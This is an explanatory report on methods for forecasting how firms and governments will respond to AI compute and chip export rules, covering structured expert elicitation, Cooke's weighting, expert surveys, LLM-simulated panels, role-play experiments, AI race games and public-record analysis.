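Someone has to supply the numbers for every actor model, and small errors in them can matter. In the five-actor example, a slight change in the executive's commitment moved the median by 20 points. An analyst could phone a few former officials and trade lawyers to ask how hard a chipmaker will fight a licence rule. *Expert elicitation* means asking them all the same questions by a fixed procedure, so that other people can compare, combine and check the answers.

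One reason to take the extra trouble is that people are bad at choosing which experts to ask. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, report that people often select experts by experience, qualifications, self-rating or peer recommendation, and that in many fields these don't correlate with good judgement under uncertainty. Besides knowing the subject, an expert has to apply that knowledge to new circumstances and express it, with its limits, in numbers. A lawyer may have handled export licences for twenty years without learning whether the outcomes she calls "likely" happen 60% or 90% of the time.

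Hemming and colleagues also cite many studies in which structured groups did as well as or better than the best-credentialed expert. A single expert sometimes beats the group, but people can rarely tell in advance which expert will. A structured process takes time and money, particularly if the experts have to meet in one place. BIS could reasonably estimate its 100 extra licence applications without one.

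### Turning "how committed?" into a question with an answer

Structured procedures ask experts only for facts, expressed as numbers and probabilities. The question "How committed is this chipmaker to defeating the licence rule?" doesn't meet that standard. One expert may say 0.8 because the chief executive sounds angry and another 0.4 because the affected sales are small, and nothing that happens later will show who was closer.

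The analyst could ask this instead: "If the licence rule takes effect by 1 March 2027, what is the probability that the chipmaker will ask a US federal court to block it within 90 days?" This question specifies an action, a deadline and a condition, and anyone can check the outcome afterwards. Suing is expensive and can damage goodwill, so the expert's answer is evidence of how much of its power the company will use. To learn how long the company will keep resisting, the analyst can then ask, "If the court refuses, will the company appeal within 60 days?" The analyst can also ask for a quantity, such as how much the company will report spending on lobbying in the quarter after the rule takes effect. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes between eliciting the probability of an event and eliciting the value of a measurable quantity.

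The probability that a company will sue can't be used directly as its commitment score, because it also depends on the company's power. If the probability is 30%, the company may care little about the rule, or it may care a great deal but expect to lose in court. It helps to ask experts about several actions that differ in cost, such as sending a comment letter, paying for a trade association's campaign, suing, and moving sales abroad. Each question should be asked twice, once assuming the rule takes effect and once assuming it doesn't, because the company might have moved some sales abroad anyway. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be checked against what happens.

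Analysts can misread an expert's conditional probability as the effect of the rule. A licence rule is more likely to take effect if chipmakers have already decided to accept it. An expert who believes this should give a low probability of a lawsuit given that the rule takes effect. But an official would be wrong to conclude that she could impose the same rule on an unwilling industry without being sued. Specifying in the scenario how the rule is introduced can reduce this problem, for example "BIS publishes it without consultation and it takes effect that day".

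A question's wording needs as much care as its condition. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to ask whether AI companies would renege on their safety commitments, many of which were too vague. Anthropic, for example, had promised security that would make it "unlikely" that non-state attackers could steal its models, but hadn't put a figure on "unlikely". The question therefore counted only baseline or gating conditions that follow words such as "will", "shall" or "commit to". A company would renege if it formally withdrew or weakened such a promise, which anyone can check by comparing versions of the document, or if credible evidence showed that it had failed to keep it. Doubtful cases would go in the company's favour. An analyst who asks whether a cloud provider will "comply" with a record-keeping rule needs similar definitions.

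### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In the *Delphi* method, each expert answers a questionnaire without knowing who else is on the panel. A facilitator sends back a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again, for one or more further rounds. As *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes it, the facilitator then combines the final answers mathematically. Suppose five experts put the chance that the chipmaker will sue at 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 80%. The summary shows the median, 25%, and the reason for the 80% estimate, which is that the company has just hired a team of appeal lawyers. The other experts may raise their estimates, or one may reply that the lawyers are working on a patent case.

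The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adapts Delphi by having the experts talk to one another. The experts first investigate the question and privately give a best estimate with lower and upper limits. The facilitator shows them how their answers compare and leads a discussion, in which they challenge each other's evidence and check whether they interpret the question the same way, for example whether joining a trade association's lawsuit counts. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

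Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 future measurements at the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of turtle strandings and the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C. They divided 76 participants at random into eight groups and later compared their estimates with the real figures. The pooled group estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved both. Other teams have used IDEA in intelligence analysis and to predict which research findings will replicate, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. The reef result is encouraging, but predicting responses to compute rules is different because stakeholders can react to the forecast. For example, a chipmaker that learns that officials expect no lawsuit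 may decide to file one.

The *Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (SHELF) is a method for reaching a single distribution that the whole group accepts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The facilitator trains the experts in probability, has them practise on a toy problem, and asks about their evidence and any vested interests. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, maximum, median, and lower and upper quartiles for each quantity. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows all the curves to the group, which discusses why they differ.

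Because the experts may never agree, the SHELF facilitator asks them what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the whole discussion. A former Nvidia engineer and a former export official can keep their own opinions about whether a chipmaker would redesign its products and still agree on what that observer would believe.

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with equal weighting and with Cooke's classical model, using a panel helping to plan a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three methods beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. Results from one medical panel are weak evidence that SHELF would also do best on chip licences.

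### Weighting the experts by their record

*Cooke's classical model* doesn't require the experts to discuss anything with each other. They answer *seed questions*, to which only the analyst knows the answers, and the analyst gives more weight to the experts who do well. For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

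If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the intervals in about those proportions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the test statistic as

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where N is the number of seeds, pₖ is the probability she gave to interval k, and sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in it. Her calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, I, rewards narrow ranges. For each seed it is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), where rₖ is the fraction of the plausible range that interval k takes up, and the analyst averages it over all the seeds. The expert's weight is then proportional to

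C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst chooses the cut-off α that gives the combined panel the best score on the seeds.

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, answer ten seed questions about how firms responded to earlier rules. One question might be how many days a chipmaker took to announce a product that complied with a new limit, and another how far its sales to the affected country fell in the next quarter. Anna gives wide ranges, and Ben, who used to work in the industry, gives narrow ones.

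| | Below 5% point | 5% point to median | Median to 95% point | Above 95% point | C | I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 96% |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 4% |

Half of the true answers fell outside ranges that Ben thought were 90% certain to contain them. T is 1.5 for Anna and 10.6 for Ben. Ben's answers are twice as informative as Anna's, but this does little to offset his poor calibration, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude him. Suppose Anna then gives a 30% chance that a chipmaker will file more than 20 licence applications in ninety days, and Ben gives a 90% chance. The panel's forecast would be 60% with equal weights and 32% with Cooke's weights and no cut-off.

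The calculation assumes that the seeds are independent, but seeds about firms' past responses may well not be. If most of them concern one export rule, and the government unexpectedly delayed enforcing it, the delay could push many of the true answers outside a careful expert's ranges. Calleo estimates that 21 seeds in a study of political violence, which covered similar quantities in different regions and periods, carried only as much information as about 11 independent ones. In his simulations, the classical score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

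A simple correction reduces the number of seeds counted and divides T by the same factor. If Anna and Ben's ten seeds counted as only five, Ben's C would rise to 0.15 and his weight from 4% to 26%, and the panel's forecast would go from 32% to 46% without any new information about the chipmaker. Calleo warns that such corrections make the score mean what it is supposed to mean but may not improve the forecasts. In his simulations, the corrected weights did about as well as the classical ones, or slightly worse.

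It is also unclear how much Cooke's weights improve on a plain average. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies that favours the weights, while Williams and colleagues describe earlier comparisons in which equal weights did about as well, or produced better calibrated but less informative forecasts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that some early tests judged the method by its own scoring formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Such tests would tend to favour Cooke's method. For compute rules, where good seed questions are scarce, equal weights are probably the safer default.

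### What AI experts have been asked

Several recent studies surveyed people who follow AI about thresholds, chips and regulation. Some collected respondents' own preferences and others their predictions. An analyst who confuses the two will mistake what experts want for what firms will do.

The largest study of preferences is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025). In September and October 2024, they invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society. The 166 who took part rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to +2. They broadly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (mean 1.56). Their ratings varied most on whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute (mean 0.28), but they agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (mean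 1.20).

The most useful result for a stakeholder map is that private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. This is some evidence that industry staff are lukewarm about such thresholds rather than fiercely opposed. But they answered anonymously as individuals, and a company's lobbyists may take a harder line than its researchers. The experts also agreed (1.44) that companies may play down risks to stay within risk thresholds, which is close to a prediction but has no date, named company or probability.

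Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, collected both preferences and predictions. They ran a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method meant to bring out disagreements on questions with no single right answer. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds in 2024. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The second round had new questions and admitted new people, so it did not show whether experts change their minds after seeing each other's answers, which a conventional Delphi would show.

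In the first round, the panel rated several statements separately for probability and desirability. Nearly half thought it desirable for governments to severely restrict larger and more capable models on safety grounds within a few years, but only 9% thought it likely. In the second round, 58% agreed that the EU should proactively regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips behind AI, just short of the 60% that Ojanen and colleagues required for even low consensus. That statement was about what the EU should do, and the closest one to a forecast of firms' responses was that EU regulation would hinder innovation and lead companies, investors and skilled workers to settle elsewhere. The panel was sceptical, with 19% rating this likely and 46% unlikely. However, the statement combines several outcomes and gives no date, and a panel with only two industry members may not be the best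 judge of when companies leave.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked for predictions about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that it received 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents moved sliders from 0 to 100 to show how concentrated the most advanced AI would be and how coherent its governance would be. More than 80% expected governance to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. They were split on concentration, with 46% expecting a few actors to dominate and 54% expecting dozens to have the capability. Only a tenth of respondents were near the middle, so averaging the concentration scores would give a forecast that few of them held.

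The survey also included conditional questions. For instance, 53% thought that a conflict between the US and China would concentrate AI capabilities further, and 43% thought the same of a binding international treaty. These are predictions of outcomes, not of what any particular company or government would do to bring them about.

Crowd forecasts have firmer deadlines. Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site estimated the chance that the United States would implement new or expanded export controls on advanced AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025. Their consensus fell from 56% on 31 July to 10% by early December, partly because less of the year remained. The question is much easier to score than a slider about 2035, but it concerns the government's decision to act. An analyst could use it to estimate how likely the scenario is, and would still need separate questions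 about how chipmakers would respond.

### Who is on the panel, and who agrees with whom

The balance-of-power survey shows how much the choice of panel can matter. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected AI capabilities to be concentrated, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over, who were the largest age group. A younger panel might have reversed the majority. 84% of respondents lived in North America, which would be a serious weakness if the question were how Chinese firms will respond to a chip rule.

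Defenders of elicitation reply that informal consultation has the same problem but makes it harder to see. The organisers of a structured study at least publish who took part, and they can recruit more widely. Hemming and colleagues asked participants to nominate both obvious experts and people with some insight who would not usually count as experts. But a diverse panel can still lack the knowledge it needs. If only a chipmaker's staff know its plans, the analyst has to invite them despite their conflicts of interest and duties of confidentiality, or do without that knowledge.

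Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears, is easier to deal with. To limit it, experts using SHELF give the extremes before the median, and those using IDEA give private estimates before seeing the group's. Background material can also anchor people, so Hemming and colleagues supplied past data only where it was public and the question would otherwise have been unclear. Second-round estimates may still drift towards the group's average, although in the reef study they became more accurate. Such drift would be worrying if it took experts on chip policy towards a figure from one company's press release.

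Discussion can also produce a false consensus, if junior members defer to a former minister or everyone tires of arguing. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains that IDEA keeps the estimates anonymous in both rounds and does not ask the group to agree. SHELF's impartial observer lets people acknowledge a colleague's argument without giving up their own view, but SHELF still produces one answer. When a panel is as divided as the one on AI concentration, the analyst should run the actor model once with each camp's scores instead of asking the experts to compromise.

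The shortage of resolved questions is harder to fix. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that an analyst would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration, and governments haven't adopted nearly enough compute rules to supply that many. The analyst can use seed questions from related subjects, such as older export controls, or ask about events in the next few months and build a record over time. Questions from other subjects may reward the wrong expertise, and short-term questions may favour people good at predicting that little will happen. Conditional questions resolve even more slowly, since many of the conditions are never met.

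### Simulated experts

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) proposes a method that could help when suitable experts are scarce, in which a single large language model plays the entire panel. In a test on Germany's energy transition up to 2050, the model played five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. Ross and Ross instructed these simulated experts to argue and not to converge too quickly, but required them to agree on one answer for each item.

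The characters chose 15 factors, such as policy stringency and public acceptance, gave each three possible states, and scored how each state of one factor would help or hinder each state of the others. A computer used the scores to generate 10,000 possible paths to 2050. The model that played these characters then played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and environmental groups, who chose a path. Finally, it played three specialists, who converted that path into numbers for energy models. The simulated stakeholders' role was to weigh up the options, rather than to predict what real stakeholders would do next.

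Ross and Ross say that their approach can produce a set of scenarios in days instead of months. For validation, they offer a "Glass Box", which means they keep full transcripts (more than 250,000 words in this case) so that anyone can trace a score back to the argument behind it. Most human workshops provide less than this, and the transcripts would help a reader find a bad argument, but they can't show that the scores are accurate. To test that, somebody would have to compare the scores with a human panel's answers or, better, with what happened.

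Five characters played by one model may also be less useful than five experts. Averaging works because people who know different things tend to make different mistakes. Characters that share a model share its training data, so they may all be wrong about a chipmaker for the same reason. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, which might help a little.

An analyst could score a simulated panel on seed questions, as Cooke's method scores people. The answers may be in the model's training data, so the seed questions would have to concern events after that data ends. Until someone runs this test on compute rules, a simulated panel is better used to find ambiguities in draft questions and list responses the analyst has overlooked than to supply the probabilities.

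## Having people play the actors

In *simulated interaction*, people play the parties to a dispute, deal with one another and reach a decision, which the analyst takes as the forecast. Expert panels describe the actors before any of them has moved, and formal actor models then calculate the moves with a formula chosen in advance. The argument for role-playing is that a company's actions often depend on how the others treat it along the way. For example, a chipmaker may enter talks over a licence rule hoping for a higher threshold, learn that its largest customer has already accepted the government's version, and settle the same afternoon. A forecast based on the chipmaker's commitment that morning could be wrong even if the analyst had scored that commitment accurately.

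*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) includes an anecdote that supports role-playing. In 1999 the New Zealand government split its remaining electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from what they believed about the market. They also tried game theory, which one manager called no help at all, and later found that the role-play had been right, "as we were to find out to our cost". Green's experiments are better evidence, because this is one manager's recollection and companies whose role-plays failed have less reason to talk about them.

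### Briefs, meetings and a recorded decision

Green's simulations needed little more than students, spare rooms and printed briefs. One was of a nurses' strike over a pay offer much smaller than the rise management had already given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read a description of their own role, adopted it, and only then read about the dispute. They wore name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings, and could improvise if they stayed true to the brief. If the two sides hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator, as the law at the time required.

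Most groups took 45 minutes to an hour. Each player then recorded the group's decision by matching it to a list of possible outcomes. Players who ran out of time recorded what they thought the group would have decided. Green repeated the exercise with 22 groups, so he could see how often each outcome occurred.

An analyst could use the same method for the American licence rule on remote access. One player would be the chipmaker's head of government affairs, another would run a foreign data centre with Chinese customers, and others would represent BIS and a cloud company. Each would have private instructions, which for the data centre might include how much business it would give up before looking for another chip supplier. After an hour of meetings, threats and side deals, the players would report whether the chipmaker had applied for licences, dropped the data centre, gone to court or won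 a higher threshold. The analyst would have to guess at some of the instructions, since firms keep their real plans to themselves.

Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, but this may not matter much. For a dispute among steel executives, Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people good with numbers in eight groups. Five of those eight groups predicted the real decision, as did five of the nine groups without this casting. Two groups of experienced negotiators and managers played the nurses' dispute for an hour and a half without settling it, though both then correctly said how it would have ended. The samples are tiny, but the results are encouraging for anyone who can't recruit chip executives as players.

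The method is also fairly cheap. Green estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to write a good description, and that ten role-plays with six students each would cost about as much as another ten hours of the expert's time.

### Game theorists against students

In the first study, Green emailed 558 game theorists and received forecasts from 21. Other students forecast the same conflicts using only their own judgement. All the forecasters worked from the same descriptions and chose from the same lists of outcomes. Commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict, so Green added three disputes similar to those that game theorists had tried to predict in their own research (*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, 2005). The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched what happened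 in the eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales scheme | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Two telecoms companies, over a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
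| Steel executives, over buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her employer, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over water from the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and their managers, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages count every conflict equally and cover 354 forecasts by students using their own judgement, 101 by game theorists and 105 from role-plays. Few people would have predicted the results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, asked 77 people how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-players and 30% for students.

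A wrong forecast can still be useful. The steel company bought two new plants, so a forecast that it would buy one would have helped a plant-maker more than a forecast that it would buy none. Green therefore had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. The role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 and the game theorists' 4.3, while options picked at random would have averaged 4.1.

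Role-playing did better still when Green took the most common outcome among the groups as a single forecast. This forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. Its one miss was the artists' dispute, in which the government gave in to their demands. Even there, 29% of the groups reached the right outcome, compared with 6% for the game theorists, so role-playing would have given a minister more warning.

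### Why acting might help

People often recommend a simpler approach, imagining yourself in the other party's position. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested it on nine conflicts with 27 naval postgraduates, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students. The experts were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the conflicts were right 60% of the time.

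The role thinkers considered the parties' points of view, so understanding that the parties disagree is evidently not enough. One likely reason is that a person working alone has to imagine each offer and reply in turn, and an early mistake throws off everything after it. In a role-play, someone else supplies the replies. Players also become partisan, which helps because the real parties are biased in the same way. Green cites an experiment in which people read identical material about a legal dispute, and those told to act for the complainant formed a different view of a fair judgment from those told to act for the defendant.

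Discussion alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. The students who used their own judgement did little better than guessing, even though some of them had discussed the problem in pairs first.

A conflict that Green dropped from the later comparison also supports this explanation. In it, a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products, with nobody present to represent consumers or the regulator. Game theorists predicted the decision 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Acting seems to lose its advantage when the opponent isn't there to respond. If so, a role-play should be more useful for predicting how a chipmaker and BIS will settle the terms of a licence than for predicting whether the chipmaker's engineers will quietly design a chip that falls under the limit.

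Recalling similar cases can also help. With *structured analogies*, each expert lists past conflicts that resemble the new one, rates how similar they are, and matches each one to a possible outcome. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert can't override the analogies with a hunch. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, found that forecasts made this way were right 46% of the time across eight conflicts, compared with 32% for experts who didn't use the method. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

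That is about as accurate as role-playing and needs no actors, so it might be worth asking a former official who worked on earlier chip controls before arranging a role-play. But the 60% applies only to the experts who met both conditions, and compute rules are new enough that many experts wouldn't meet them.

### How far to trust the experiments

It is safer to count the eight conflicts than the 105 role-plays, because every group in a conflict read the same description, and a slanted one would have pushed them all the same way. Role-players beat game theorists in all eight, which would happen about once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. A single conflict is much weaker evidence. In the telecoms dispute, four of the ten groups were right, but ten people guessing at random would do at least that well 22% of the time.

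The fixed lists of outcomes are more of a problem for anyone forecasting a new rule. Green wrote most of them after the conflicts were over, when he could make sure they included the real outcome. Even so, in three conflicts most of his raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. An analyst writing a list before a compute rule takes effect may leave out the response that matters most. The lists probably don't explain the role-players' lead, since everyone used the same ones. The lead also held in the football and nurses' disputes, the two whose lists existed before the outcome. But the 62% would probably fall if the list were incomplete.

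The game theorists' 31% is less clear as evidence about game theory. They reported spending nearly 40 minutes on each conflict in the first study, and Green found no sign that they had built formal models. Economics students rated how far the game theorists had applied the theory, judging from their explanations, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. Some game theorists who declined to take part said the exercise was based on a misunderstanding of their field. One wrote that his work gives a player the tools to act optimally and does not predict what will happen.

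Green accepts that his experiments test game theorists' knowledge and not game theory itself. The experiments also don't compare role-playing with Bueno de Mesquita's models, with the weighted mean of the actors' positions, or with a Delphi panel. An analyst can conclude from them that role-playing beats asking a clever person for an opinion, but not that it beats the other methods for mapping stakeholders.

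The two main researchers also worked closely together. Armstrong supplied much of the older data. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a favourable commentary on the first study, Armstrong (2002) says he expected reviewers to reject Green's paper. With the journal editor's permission, he told Green in advance that it would be accepted if Green dealt reasonably with the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong also proposed leaving out the drug company case. He had previously argued that role-playing suits conflicts with interaction, so the exclusion isn't arbitrary, but he proposed it after seeing the scores. Putting the case back raises the game theorists' average to about 37% and the role-players' to about 63%, leaving the order unchanged.

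Armstrong was open about all this and asked someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. In 2005 Green could find no research comparing the accuracy of these methods apart from his own and Armstrong's, and the two of them also did the studies of analogies and role thinking. A replication by a sceptic would be more useful than either of them testing the methods on another conflict.

A compute rule also differs from all eight conflicts, most of which had two sides that could meet and settle. Such a rule may affect dozens of firms that never meet, and their responses can take months. The analyst would have to choose a few relationships to act out, and could easily choose the wrong ones.

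### What players do in AI games

AI policy games can include more such complications. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies compete to build AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

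In each turn, a team devises two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects. Because they have only two actions, players must decide which issues deserve their attention, which is roughly what a commitment score measures. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices and can keep their actions secret. The facilitator then determines what happens, sometimes with dice, using each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

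Compute became a source of conflict in most of the games. In around a third of the most recent ones, it was the main reason that China moved against Taiwan and seized the factories of TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker. Disruption to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the world less stable. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, at least one team usually tried to cheat. Players running companies often urged governments to take safety seriously, then neglected it themselves near the end of the game. When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitators almost always offered it the chance to delay for safety reasons, but no team took it.

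These results are worth a regulator's attention, but the game's design produced some of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies usually did. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could privately ask each one whether it wanted to defect, which may give players the idea. The facilitators had helped design the game, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many of the players already worked on AI risk or were training to.

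The game's turns are also too long for it to predict most responses to a compute rule. American elections come every two turns, so each turn covers two years, and a chipmaker's first ninety days under a licence rule would be over before any player moved. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to represent proposals for governing advanced AI, but the paper leaves out the games that used it. Those games would probably be the most useful to an analyst studying how players respond to particular rules.

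### Finding a move or estimating its probability

A game can show an analyst a response that nobody had thought of, even if the game isn't very realistic. If one group in ten would come up with a particular loophole, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 groups will. The analyst can then ask lawyers whether the loophole exists and ask an expert panel how likely firms are to use it. Players can invent freely, and the facilitator can add surprises without harm.

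Estimating a probability is much harder. The groups need the same brief, and a facilitator who nudges them towards a dramatic ending makes the count unreliable. Suppose the chipmaker sues in six of 20 role-plays. The estimate is 30%, but with so few groups the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. More groups would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't correct the bias from a brief that overstated the chipmaker's anger.

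Role-plays may still give a better idea of the risks than unaided judgement. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. People using unaided judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, while 42% of the role-plays ended in cancellation. Both methods made an agreement the more likely result, but only the role-plays gave the parties much reason to prepare for failure. The contract was cancelled. One case can't show that 42% was the right number, and testing whether such frequencies are well calibrated would require comparing them with the outcomes of many disputes.

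### One author playing every part

A cheaper substitute for role-play is a written scenario, in which one author or a small team decides what every actor does. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, recommends testing policies with scenarios. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* tests a proposal by whether an advocate can write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning no actor could do better by acting differently, given what the others are doing.

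This can expose gaps that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. In a scenario of its own, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that each side would struggle to check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So earlier in the story it added a crash programme to develop that technology, and it changed its current policy priorities to match.

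The AI Futures Project suggests testing a smaller measure by adding it to the story the author already considers most likely. If nothing changes, the author should look for a story in which the measure does matter and ask how much the original had to change to get there. For example, a reporting threshold achieves little if the developer trains its model secretly abroad, but it might achieve a lot if the developer is honest and officials need six months to prepare. The author then has to argue which developer is more likely, which is more useful than arguing about whether transparency is good.

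The AI Futures Project acknowledges that passing the test is only a minimum, since a policy can work in one plausible world and fail in most of the others. A story also follows a single path, and writing that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability" would be awkward, so readers can't easily tell which events the author is sure of. The author may also come to think the events are more likely than they are after imagining them in detail. Writing several scenarios from different starting points helps with this, but it takes more work.

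The equilibrium question has problems too. One reader of the essay objected that the question makes little sense when leaders act on ego or whim, and gave incoherent American export controls as an example. The AI Futures Project answers that actors may fail to pursue their own interests, but that the author should then explain why. A world can also have more than one equilibrium. If every cloud company would vet its customers if its rivals did, but none would bear the cost alone, then universal vetting and no vetting are both equilibria, and the author still has to choose between them.

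Scenario writers who imagine each actor's next move are also doing something close to role thinking, which scored barely better than guessing. They spend far longer on it than Green and Armstrong's students did, and they can ask outsiders for criticism. The extra time may not help much, since game theorists who spent longer on Green's conflicts were no more accurate. The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise, and values it partly because each participant pursues the goals of one role. Someone writing a scenario about a compute rule could run a few such games first and base the first draft on what the players did.

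## Reconstructing actors from the public record

An analyst can look up how an actor has voted, what it has lobbied on, whom it has sued, where it has built factories and which rules it has obeyed, whereas role-players and scenario writers have to imagine how the actor would behave. These acts leave dated documents that the analyst can find without the actor's cooperation and that other people can check. Many of the acts were also expensive, while a company can announce its support for responsible regulation at almost no cost.

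*LobbyMap Methodology* describes how the think tank InfluenceMap scores companies' climate lobbying using only public evidence. It cites research finding that voluntary sustainability reports often give a misleading "front-stage" view of how companies engage with policy. AI companies' published policy principles probably deserve similar caution.

### What one record can show

An action on the public record is strong evidence of commitment only if strongly committed actors are much more likely to take it than weakly committed ones. Suppose an analyst thinks a chipmaker is equally likely to be strongly or weakly committed to defeating a licence rule. In this invented example, 40% of strongly committed firms sue, as do 10% of weakly committed ones. If the chipmaker sues, the probability that it is strongly committed rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% by Bayes' rule. If it doesn't sue,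 the probability falls only to 40%, because most strongly committed firms don't sue either. A comment letter would be much weaker evidence than a lawsuit. If 95% of strongly committed firms and 80% of weakly committed ones send a letter, receiving one raises the probability from 50% to only 54%.

A court document can show an actor's position as well as its commitment. *Estimating Ideal Points of Organized Interests* treats amicus briefs, the arguments outsiders submit to a court, as votes, and uses them to place the 600 most active organisations on the same scale as the justices of the US Supreme Court. An analyst could do something similar for compute rules if enough firms filed briefs. But a firm may stay out of a case because it expects to lose or because its trade association has already made the argument, so its absence doesn't show it is neutral.

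Votes are easier to compare, since every legislator chooses between the same options, but a vote may reflect somebody else's position. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports results consistent with earlier research, which found that members mostly followed their national party. An analyst who treats a vote as evidence of the member's own objective might expect chipmakers to lobby that member, when they would do better to lobby the party's leaders.

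Companies have no voting record, so the closest equivalent is usually a lobbying report. Federal lobbyists in the United States file registrations, quarterly activity reports and contribution reports, all of which the public can search, according to *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports*. City Ethics reads the law as requiring a report to identify the specific issue and not just a bill number, because a client may care about only one clause of a long bill. Even a complete report doesn't have to state the client's position. Reinvent Albany (2026) lists Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin among the states that do make lobbyists disclose their positions on bills. New York requires only the bill number, even for a budget bill hundreds of pages long.

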